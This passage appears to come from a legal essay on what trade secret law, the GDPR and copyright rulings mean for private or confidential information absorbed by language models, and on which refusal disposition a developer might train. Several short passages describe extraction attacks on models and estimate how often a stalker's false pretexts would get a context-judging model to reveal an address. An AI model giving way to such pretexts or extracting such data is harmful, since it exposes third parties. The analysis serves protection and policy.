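The chemical firm also has rights under trade secret law, which overlaps with breach of confidence but has its own definitions. Under statutes in the United States and the European Union, someone who did not steal a secret can still be liable for using or revealing it, depending mostly on what they knew and when.

### What counts as a trade secret

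The United States has two main trade secret statutes. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act (1979) is a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some version, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) lets owners sue in federal court. Under both, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

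EU Directive 2016/943, which member states put into effect through their own laws, has three conditions:

- The people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A combination of facts can meet the first condition, just as a single fact can. The process sheet can therefore qualify, as it could under Mr Justice Megarry's test for confidential information.

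These definitions are meant to protect businesses, and they fit the other three cases badly. The woman's address has no commercial value to her. The shop's customer list might be a trade secret, but then the shop, rather than the woman, has the right to sue over the leak. The clinic notes are valuable to patients for reasons unrelated to competition. The firm behind the memo could argue that its knowledge of the injuries was worth money while it stayed secret, although US law gives some whistleblowers immunity.

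### Misappropriation without theft

The US statutes call the wrong *misappropriation*, and someone who stole nothing can commit it in three ways:

- *Acquiring* a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy.
- *Disclosing or using* a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through someone who got it improperly or who owed the owner a duty to keep it secret.
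- *Disclosing or using* a secret that arrived by accident or mistake, if the recipient knew this, or had reason to know it, before a "material change" of position. That means roughly a substantial commitment that would be costly to undo, such as building a factory around the process.

Under Article 4(4) of the Directive, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if the person knew, or ought to have known in the circumstances, that it came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The article is simpler because it has no separate rule for accidents and no exception for a change of position.

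Suppose the chemical firm writes to the developer a year after training, identifies the process sheet, and shows that a former employee posted it in breach of contract. The table shows how each rule applies before and after the letter.

| Rule | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a secret that someone got improperly (US) | Probably not broken, since a crawler copied an ordinary page | Broken if the developer downloads the sheet again |
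| Disclosing or using a secret that came through someone with a duty of secrecy (US) | Probably not broken | Broken if the model goes on giving out the recipe |
| Disclosing or using a secret that arrived by accident or mistake (US) | Probably not broken | Depends on whether training was a material change of position |
| Article 4(4) (EU) | Broken only if the developer ought to have known about this leak | Broken if the model goes on giving out the recipe |

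The firm could argue that the developer had reason to know from the start. But the test under the statutes is what the developer knew or had reason to know about a particular secret, so a general awareness that the web contains leaked files is probably not enough, just as it isn't in breach of confidence. The argument is stronger if the page was headed "confidential" or came from a site known for leaks, or if the developer bought the sheet as part of a failed company's archive.

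The firm may not need the rule on accidents, though that rule seems well suited to absorbed information. The former employee posted the sheet deliberately, and it reached the developer "through" someone who owed the firm a duty, even if a web archive and a dataset's curators handled it in between. The rule would matter more if the firm itself had exposed the sheet by misconfiguring a server.

In that case the developer would say that it changed its position before the letter arrived, by spending a large sum on training. The firm could reasonably reply that protection for a change of position exists for people who relied on the information, like the manufacturer who built the factory. The developer did not rely on the process sheet, since it would have trained the same model at the same cost if the crawler had missed the page.

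A change of position can also affect what a court orders. According to the official comment to the Uniform Act, a letter from the owner is enough to make a good-faith recipient a misappropriator from then on, but a court may still decline to bar the recipient from using the information. In exceptional circumstances, it can order a reasonable royalty instead. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a court can likewise order compensation if the recipient was innocent when it used the secret, an injunction would harm it disproportionately, and money would be a reasonably satisfactory substitute.

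These provisions would probably spare the developer from withdrawing a model over one recipe, but not from blocking the recipe.

### Whether the process sheet is still secret

None of this helps the firm if the sheet is no longer secret. US judges have disagreed about how quickly posting something online ends its secrecy. In *Religious Technology Center v Lerma* (1995), a federal judge in Virginia held that certain Church of Scientology texts were no longer trade secrets, partly because they had been online for ten days. In *DVD Copy Control Association v Bunner* (2004), a case about a program that broke DVD copy protection, the California Court of Appeal reasoned that a posting does not necessarily end secrecy if it is too obscure or brief for the relevant people to learn of it. The association still lost, because it got its injunction only after the program had spread very widely.

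The approach in *Bunner* fits the statutes better, since secrecy under them depends on what competitors know or can readily find out. If a few strangers and a crawler visited the page in two days, and no rival chemist did, the sheet is probably still secret. The firm's quick takedown request also helps show that it took reasonable steps to keep the sheet secret.

A developer might then argue that its own model ended the secret, because anyone can now ask a chatbot for the recipe. That depends on how the model behaves. If it produces the right temperatures only when someone pastes in the first half of the sheet, competitors can't readily get them. If it gives ten different temperature ranges and only one is right, a rival still has to do the laboratory work to find it. But if it reliably gives the firm's process in response to an ordinary question about the reaction, and chemists across the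 industry have been asking, the secret may well be gone.

That result would be harsh on the firm, especially if most of the answers came before its letter, when the developer was innocent. The firm would be left with a claim against a former employee who probably can't pay. If the model kept answering after the letter, the developer could not avoid damages for those answers by arguing that they had ended the secrecy. The Uniform Act also allows a court to keep an injunction in place for a time after a secret is lost, to remove any head start gained by the misappropriation.

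The firm's claim to an injunction weakens the longer the model gives out the recipe, so the developer has an incentive to delay blocking it. That is a good reason for courts to expect developers to act promptly.

### What two recent plaintiffs failed to show

No US court has yet applied these rules to a secret that a model absorbed from a leaked document. Two somewhat similar claims against OpenAI failed in the same federal district court in California in 2026.

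Rebecca Trinidad, representing herself, alleged that OpenAI had taken frameworks she developed in conversations with ChatGPT and turned them into products. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, dated 5 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that a plaintiff suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must prove that she possessed a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that the misappropriation caused or threatened damage.

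Trinidad did not meet the first requirement. She had described her secrets only as "protocols and frameworks", and she had given them to OpenAI by developing them in ChatGPT. The judge applied an older Supreme Court ruling that owners lose their right to a secret if they disclose it to people with no obligation to protect it. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output, and that she had never validly consented to its use. The judge held that neither point mattered, because the question was whether she had taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. He dismissed the case for good, noting that other courts had called her similar suits frivolous.

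Trinidad's claim was weak and she had no lawyer, so her case is a poor test of the law. The court's reasoning also leaves room for stronger claims. It relied on OpenAI having no duty of confidentiality, so a business whose contract with a developer includes such a duty would be in a different position. The chemical firm also has a stronger claim than Trinidad did, because it never gave the sheet to anyone at the developer and its former employee had no right to give it away. But the firm should avoid being as vague as Trinidad was. The formal "Notice of Ownership" she sent OpenAI did not help her, because claiming to own information does not make it secret.

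The other plaintiff, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, finding that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they used anything stolen once they worked there. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026). The order gave xAI until 17 March to try again (Tishler, 2026).

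xAI amended its complaint and lost again on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Moreno (2026), in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, reports that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Lin did not let xAI amend again.

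xAI could point to the people who had taken its secrets and say where they went to work, and that was not enough. The chemical firm doesn't even have a person who moved from one company to the other. It does have two things xAI lacked: a model that recites the sheet is direct evidence that the developer received it, and the letter fixes a date from which the developer knew.

Use of a secret that never shows in the model's output would be much harder to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court never reached the question of how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret. If nobody has recognised the firm's recipe in the model's output, the firm may have nothing to put in a complaint.

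### Use, independent discovery and clean rooms

The statutes forbid using a secret as well as disclosing it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of US law that judges often follow, reads "use" broadly enough to cover relying on a secret to speed up research. So it isn't enough for a developer to block the exact wording of the process sheet if the model still recommends the firm's temperature range to rivals. The range is part of the secret, so stating it in any wording is a disclosure.

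A developer can also use a secret without disclosing it. Suppose the developer sells a service in which AI agents design chemical processes, and the agents start their experiments near the right temperature because of what the model absorbed. The customer receives a working process, perhaps with a slightly different temperature, and nobody sees the firm's figures. If the developer has received the firm's letter, it is arguably using the secret to sell its service.

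But trade secret law, unlike patent law, does not let the firm stop someone who works out the same chemistry alone. The federal Act excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from "improper means", and Article 3 of the Directive lists independent discovery as a lawful way to acquire a secret. If a rival's chemists find the temperature range through their own experiments, they may use it and even publish it.

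The same answer from a model can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how the model arrived at it. The developer has a good argument that the model discovered the range independently if it worked the range out from published reaction data, but not if it recalled the range from the process sheet. As the earlier evidence on memorisation showed, you can't tell from the output alone which happened.

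Companies have long had to prove the same thing about people, and they usually do it with a *clean room*. They give the work to people who have never had the protected material, control what reaches them, and record everything they receive and produce. The best-known example comes from copyright. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted its own version of the start-up software in IBM's personal computer. Engineers who had studied IBM's code wrote a description of what the software did, and a programmer who had not seen the code wrote a new version from the description.

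That arrangement works for copyright because copyright protects the wording of the code but not its functions. A trade secret needs a stricter version. If someone who had read the process sheet wrote "heat the mixture to this range" in the description, the people in the clean room would learn the secret. Someone outside the room has to check that nothing in the description comes from the secret.

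A chatbot can contaminate a clean room without anyone noticing. If a rival's chemists are working in isolation and ask a model for advice, it may give them the information the procedure was meant to keep out, and their records would then show where they got it. Firms that depend on clean rooms have reason to use a model trained only on vetted data, or to keep general chatbots out.

A developer could run a clean-room test by training a second model in the same way but without the process sheet, then asking both models the same questions about the reaction. If both recommend the firm's range equally often, the sheet probably made no difference. If only the original model recommends it, the recommendation almost certainly came from the sheet. The test is expensive for a large model, and a small model might not behave like a large one, so few firms could insist on it.

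### The enzyme dispute of 2026

In September 2026 a biologist raised this question about a real discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own. Anthropic had about 950 of them search DNA data for 21 hours.

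Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One, in viruses that infect bacteria, combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART. Nobody knew what it did or had shown that it could edit anything.

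Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told the *New York Times* that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the story, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that he also told the newspaper he had first come across the enzymes, which his team nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing, and that they regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts.

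Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he thought the real issue was whether the AI had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre was not reassured, and *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he decided to stop using Claude.

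CNN covered the story on 8 October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. But he did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and acknowledged that he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description suggested. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

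Anthropic's technical report gives some support to his suggestion about human guidance. According to Bot Mutiny, the report divides the work into a search that ran "without human intervention" and a later stage in which the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

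The denial about training also needs explaining, because Anthropic states in its public notice that it does train on some conversations, including those of users who have opted in. Both statements can be true if the denial covers only the models that ran the search, or if Anthropic means something narrower by "transcripts". Anthropic could resolve this by naming the models and saying what conversation data, if any, went into them.

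If Anthropic's account is correct, the team's chats played no part, and this is an ordinary case of two groups finding the same thing. That is easy to believe because the repeats are visible in DNA data that anyone can search, and earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems".

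### What evidence could settle it

The match between the two findings is weak evidence by itself that the model had trained on the team's work. Its strength depends almost entirely on how hard the repeats are to find without help. Suppose a model that had never seen the work would find them with probability *a*, and a model that had trained on it would find them with probability *b*. Finding them then multiplies the odds that the model had trained on the work by *b*/*a*. In an invented example, a sceptic starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it had, and *b* is 0.9. The discovery raises that chance to about 17% if *a* is 0.5, and to about 91% if *a* is 0.01.

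Anthropic could test whether the team's chats contributed to the discovery by running the search again with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that the original search took 949 sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours, so a large company could feasibly repeat it several times. If the older model usually found the system, the chats would not be necessary to explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be worse at biology.

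Anthropic's records could provide more direct evidence. An independent examiner could check whether the team's accounts allowed training, search the training data for phrases only this team would have used, such as "jumbotron", and check who had opened the conversations. Anthropic is in effect claiming that it ran a clean room, with the chats kept away from both the model and the biologists. Companies normally back that claim with records.

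The full instructions and logs from the search would help assess Mestre's other suggestion. If the first prompt told the agents to look for repeats beside reverse transcriptases, much of the discovery came from human knowledge. If the prompt was general and the logs show an agent noticing the repeats while reading the sequence, Anthropic's description is better supported. Recul quotes one agent's published remark that it could see the repeats "by eye". The remark suggests how the agent found the pattern, but not whether earlier training had made it more likely to look there.

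Mestre's team would have to produce evidence too. Dated drafts and analyses would show what they knew and when, and a biologist whom both sides trust could compare them with Anthropic's report without publishing either. Agreement on the repeats would prove little, because both groups were looking at the same viruses, but a shared mistake or the same arbitrary choice about where the system begins and ends would be much stronger evidence. The biologist could also prompt the model with the start of an unpublished draft and see whether it produces the rest. Failure to do so would prove little, since fine-tuning can bring out text that ordinary prompts miss.

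Proof that Anthropic had trained on the chats would not by itself give the team a trade secret claim. They would also have to show that the unpublished finding had economic value, which is plausible if ART turns out to be useful for editing genes, and that they took reasonable steps to keep it secret. On the reasoning in *Trinidad*, whether their steps were reasonable would depend on whether Anthropic had any duty to keep their conversations confidential.

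A colleague in Copenhagen who contributed to the research but never used Claude would have a stronger moral complaint than the person who typed it in. The colleague had no way to opt out of training, and neither did the man whose sister tells a chatbot about his addiction.

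## What data protection law lets a person demand of a model's developer

Trade secret law does not help a woman whose address leaked, and breach of confidence would usually require her to show that the developer had notice. Data protection law requires less of her and gives people rights over information about them, even if the holder is a company they have never dealt with. The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein and binds foreign companies that offer services there. The UK has a close copy.

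### Lawful basis and the four main rights

The GDPR protects *personal data*, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company. An address is personal data even if many people have seen it.

Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data needs a *lawful basis*. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone mentioned in a web crawl, so developers tend to rely on their *legitimate interests*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions for using this basis:

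1. The developer has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive way would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest.

Most disputes will be about the third condition. It depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as whether they had any link with the developer and whether they know their data is online. The woman had no reason to expect that a chatbot would learn an address she gave to a shop.

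Health data has stricter rules. The GDPR forbids processing it unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB quotes the EU Court of Justice, which requires a clear, deliberate act by that person, so the exception doesn't cover therapy notes posted by hackers. A developer could argue that it never knew the notes were there, with some support from a 2019 case about Google, in which the Court accepted that a search engine need apply the rule on sensitive data only when someone asks it to remove a link. But the developer can't rely on that argument after the patient writes to it about the notes.

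The woman and the patient have four main rights against the developer:

- *Access*: to learn whether it is processing data about them, and to get a copy.
- *Rectification*: to have inaccurate data corrected.
- *Erasure*: to have data deleted in certain circumstances, for example if the developer processed it unlawfully.
- *Objection*: to make a developer that relies on legitimate interests stop, for reasons to do with their own situation. The developer can refuse only if it shows compelling grounds that override theirs, or needs the data for legal claims.

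These rights help only people who suspect that a developer has their data. The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from another source, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board wants authorities to be strict about allowing this exception for web scraping. In practice, developers publish a general notice, which people who have never heard of the company won't read.

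### Whether the weights contain personal data

The four rights clearly apply to the stored training files and to a chatbot's answers, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to the model's weights. If the weights contain no personal data, the woman can require the developer to delete the file and block the answers, but not to change the model itself.

In July 2024, the Commissioner for Data Protection in the German city-state of Hamburg took the view that large language models do not store personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Commissioner's paper, uses the example of a woman called Mia Müller, whose name a model processes as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It argues that none of these tokens refers to anybody, and that the weights reflect only patterns such as "ller" often following "Mü". The Commissioner contrasts the tokens with IP addresses and vehicle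 identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. Those also look meaningless, but they are meant to identify a particular device or car, and through it a person.

The Commissioner also argues that extracting data from a model is too difficult to make that data personal. Under the Court's case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate cost or labour. The Commissioner says extraction takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany if it involves defeating safeguards, and normally requires the training data to confirm that the output is genuine. One research team had reported spending only $200, but the Commissioner objects that this paid for 25 million queries and left out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they compared the results with. The Commissioner concludes that people have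 rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and that a business may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument from tokens would also imply that a file of customers' addresses isn't personal data, which it obviously is, because the letters in a text file don't refer to anyone individually either. The argument from effort is better, but it is weaker than it was. The later recovery of most of a *Harry Potter* novel for a few dollars shows that extraction can be cheap, though it doesn't refute the Commissioner, because a famous book is far easier to recover than one address. A stalker who extracts an address can also check whether it is right by going there.

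The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position in the same month. In its view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised, and the prompt is the key to them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key has to be decided separately for each application.

The EDPB's opinion, which the Irish authority had requested, followed in December 2024 and was closer to VISCHER's position than to Hamburg's. It accepts that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that information can relate to a person even in encoded form. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract such data from the model directly or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available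 technology. A model that only employees can use may therefore count as anonymous where a public one would not.

The EDPB permits only an "insignificant" likelihood that a model will reveal personal data, but it gives no number. Some cases are still easy to judge. A public chatbot that gives the woman's address once in a thousand attempts should fail, because someone could use a program to repeat the question until the address appears. A probability of 10^−21 should pass for as long as it stays that low.

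The test favours third parties in two ways. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a developer can't rely on a low average. The developer must also document its case, and if an authority can't confirm from the documents that the protective measures worked, it may find a breach on that ground alone. The EDPB adds that resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model can resist others.

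Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that models rarely memorise personal data, so the law should focus on what they disclose. One of Stout's figures, about 0.1%, comes from dividing the memorised passages confirmed in the GPT-2 study by all of its more than 600,000 outputs. But the researchers had checked only a small selection of those outputs, chosen as likely to contain memorised text. The true rate could be higher, and an overall rate is a poor guide to the risk to a particular person.

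Stout is more persuasive when warning against treating invented details as leaks. But under the GDPR, a false statement about a real person can still be personal data. Otherwise, people would have nothing to correct under the right to rectification.

### Two copyright rulings on the same question

Courts in Munich and London considered whether a model contains its training material in November 2025, in cases about copyright.

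GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from all their training data and store no particular text. The Munich Regional Court held that the models did contain the lyrics, and that these were copies even though they were spread across the weights as probabilities. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

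Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because the model did not store any of Getty's photographs and never had.

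The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich case involved songs that the model reproduced nearly word for word, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that the photographs were not in the weights at all. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it, and Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on this point.

Neither court was interpreting the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning supports the patient's case. If a model can recite her therapy notes, splitting them into numbers should probably matter no more than it did for the songs. The London court's reasoning would help a developer whose model had trained on the notes but could not reproduce any of them.

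### What happened when people complained

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. When the service returned, Europeans could use a form to object to their data being used in training. They could also have inaccurate information erased, but OpenAI said correcting it was not yet technically possible. A task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

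In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still working on it in March 2025.

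That month noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had committed no such crimes, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim after OpenAI connected it to web search. Noyb argued that the falsehood could still be in the model, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model.

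Holmen's case doesn't fit the idea of absorbed information well, because the false claim about murders was presumably not in the training data. OpenAI therefore had no record to amend. Correcting the model would mean making a false sentence less probable without also making true ones less probable.

OpenAI has sometimes used a much blunter method, cutting ChatGPT off with an error whenever it is about to print a particular name. In late 2024 users noticed this happening with the name David Mayer and a handful of others. These included Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and restored it.

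A filter like this blocks the false story about Hood, but it also blocks every true sentence about him and everyone else with his name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class register. The filter also sat outside the model and did not apply to businesses that used the same model through OpenAI's API. A similar filter would only partly protect the woman, because a user could ask who lives at her address without naming her.

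### What the request forms promise

OpenAI (2025) says people can ask it to remove "verifiable personal data from model outputs", which covers the model's answers but not its weights. People without an account can use its removal form, but the form asks for the prompts that produced the information, so the woman would first have to get ChatGPT to reveal her address.

Anthropic says in its notice for non-users that it will answer GDPR requests within a month, or within three if they are complex. It may ask for proof of identity, and it may refuse if it has a lawful reason. If Claude gives false information about someone, the company will make "a reasonable effort" to correct it, but warns that this may not be possible. It also promises to stop processing a person's data after a valid objection, but it is unclear what that means for a model already trained on the data.

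The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests measures that could strengthen a developer's claim to a legitimate interest, though it does not require them in every case. Developers could let people report memorised data along with the prompts that reveal it, so that engineers can reproduce the problem and test a remedy. They could also leave a gap between collecting data and training on it, and let people object during that period without giving reasons.

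### The address and the clinic notes

In one letter, the woman should request access to her data, object to its use, and ask for its erasure. The developer can search its stored training text for her address, delete the entry, leave it out of the next model, and block it from appearing in answers. It would have difficulty giving a compelling reason to refuse, because one private address adds nothing to a chatbot. She has to give the developer her address to have it removed, and the developer should use it only for that purpose.

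Whether she can demand a change to the current model depends on the EDPB's test. If a determined stranger could get her address out of it, the model contains her personal data. An authority could then order the developer to erase part of the training data or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. Any order has to be proportionate, though, so an authority is unlikely to order a large model erased over one address that a filter can block. If the model only inferred the address, she can still object to the answer.

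The patient has a stronger legal claim but would find it harder to pursue. She would have to tell one more company that she was in therapy. The notes may use initials, so she might also have to supply details from her sessions before anyone could find them. She would have to repeat this with every developer that might have crawled the page. The clinic could write for all its patients, but Anthropic, for one, requires evidence that a representative has authority to act. Without that authority, the clinic could at least warn developers that stolen health records are in circulation.

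### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, so the existing rules still apply.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The member states rejected this, as European regulators had urged (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they accepted a new article on AI. The article would expressly allow developers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many already do so, on what Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls rather shaky legal ground.

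The noyb statement *AI*, published two days after the vote, calls the plan "digital expropriation". It says that AI companies' interests would generally prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers, and that the plan's safeguards repeat existing duties. The complaint about safeguards is fair, since the right to object already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interests. The claim that companies' interests would generally prevail may be overstated. On Cornelißen's reading, the developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and the woman could still argue that hers come first.

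The patient would lose more, because the member states' text would allow health data in training data if nobody had collected it on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from others. This would give developers a legal way to leave the clinic notes in the weights, which is hard to find in the present rules. Because the duty would apply only to data the company found, a developer could also reduce its obligations by not looking.

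### The United States

The US has no general federal law like the GDPR. Stout surveys the federal privacy statutes and finds that each covers only particular businesses. The health privacy law, HIPAA, binds clinics, insurers and the firms that work for them. It would apply to the clinic that lost the notes, but not to a developer that scraped them from the web.

About twenty states have general privacy laws, so a person's rights depend on where she lives. California's law is among the strongest, but it exempts much publicly available information, as well as lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern. These exemptions should not defeat the woman's claim, because nobody lawfully made the stolen database public, although a developer might say that it had no reason to suspect this. The law's right to deletion is also limited to data that a business collected *from* the person,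 whereas the developer got her address from a web page.

Stout also says that California law does not treat a model's weights as personal information. This is hard to reconcile with an amendment the state passed in 2024, which says that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote it, had disapprovingly called the Hamburg paper's position "fascinating" in comments to Bloomberg Tax. Like the EDPB's test, California's wording depends on what people can get out of the system.

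### Who has no claim

The chemical firm can't use any of these rights, because a recipe is not information about a human being. It has to rely on the law of confidence and trade secrets. The firm behind the memo is in the same position, but the managers named in the memo could ask a developer to erase its information about them. They might not succeed, because the GDPR lets a developer refuse where freedom of expression and information requires it.

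If a woman tells a chatbot about her brother's addiction, the GDPR lets him object to the company's training on what she wrote, though he would first have to find out about it. He has no claim against her under the GDPR because it exempts what people do in their private lives, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot.

The GDPR does not protect the dead, but it lets each country make its own rules. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. Elsewhere, a patient's rights over her therapy notes may end when she dies, even though the notes can still embarrass her family. Her husband and children can make requests only about the passages that concern them.

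## Which disposition to train: refusing, judging by context, not using, and staying honest

Data protection law gives people rights over what a model has absorbed about them, but most of them will never learn that they have anything to complain about. Their protection depends in practice on how the model behaves when a stranger asks. A developer could train any of four dispositions:

- *Answer everything.* The model supplies whatever it can.
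- *Refuse fixed categories.* The model declines requests on a published list, such as home addresses and medical records, whoever is asking.
- *Judge by context.* The model considers who wants the information, about whom and why, and answers if that fits the norms of the setting it came from.
- *Neither disclose nor use.* The model withholds confidential information and also keeps it from shaping other answers.

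The table shows what each would probably do in the four cases.

| Disposition | The address | The process sheet | The memo | The clinic notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | Gives it to anyone, including a stalker | Gives rivals the recipe | Tells injured people what the firm knew | Reveals patients' therapy |
| Refuse fixed categories | Withholds it | Often answers, because the recipe looks like ordinary chemistry | Answers, unless internal documents are on the list | Withholds them |
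| Judge by context | Withholds it, unless the user tells a convincing story | Withholds it if the request names the firm | Can weigh the injured people's interests | Withholds them, with the same weakness |
| Neither disclose nor use | Withholds it | Advises only from other sources | Withholds it, and may recommend the dangerous product | Withholds them, and keeps them out of hiring advice |

### What each disposition costs

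A model that answers everything is the most helpful to its users and the easiest to predict, but third parties bear all the harm. It handles only the memo case well, and even there it might produce an invented memo as readily as the real one.

A fixed list protects the woman and the patients best, because a stalker can't talk the model into an exception. Users lose little when the information is stolen, because the people entitled to it can usually get it elsewhere. The shop has the woman's address on her order, and the therapist has the original notes. The rule does more harm when a category is too broad. A plumber who works from home wants customers to find the address, and a biographer may need to know where a novelist lived in 1850. A list also misses whatever doesn't resemble its categories. The chemical firm would like "recipes" added, but then the model couldn't help chemists.

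A model that judges by context can distinguish the plumber from the woman. But most of what it knows about the context comes from the user, and a stalker can claim to be a courier, a cousin or a police officer. Suppose the model accepts one false story in twenty. If the attempts are independent, a stalker who tries 14 stories has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting the address. The woman also can't know in advance what the model will do, because that depends on what users will tell it.

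A model that neither uses nor discloses confidential information would serve users worst when the information could protect them. Suppose a parent asks whether the product in the memo is safe for a child. A model that ignores the memo may recommend a product that its training data shows is injuring people. Whether the model should reveal wrongdoing is a separate question, but strict non-use rules out even a vague warning. Strict non-use is also the hardest disposition to verify.

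### What developers have published

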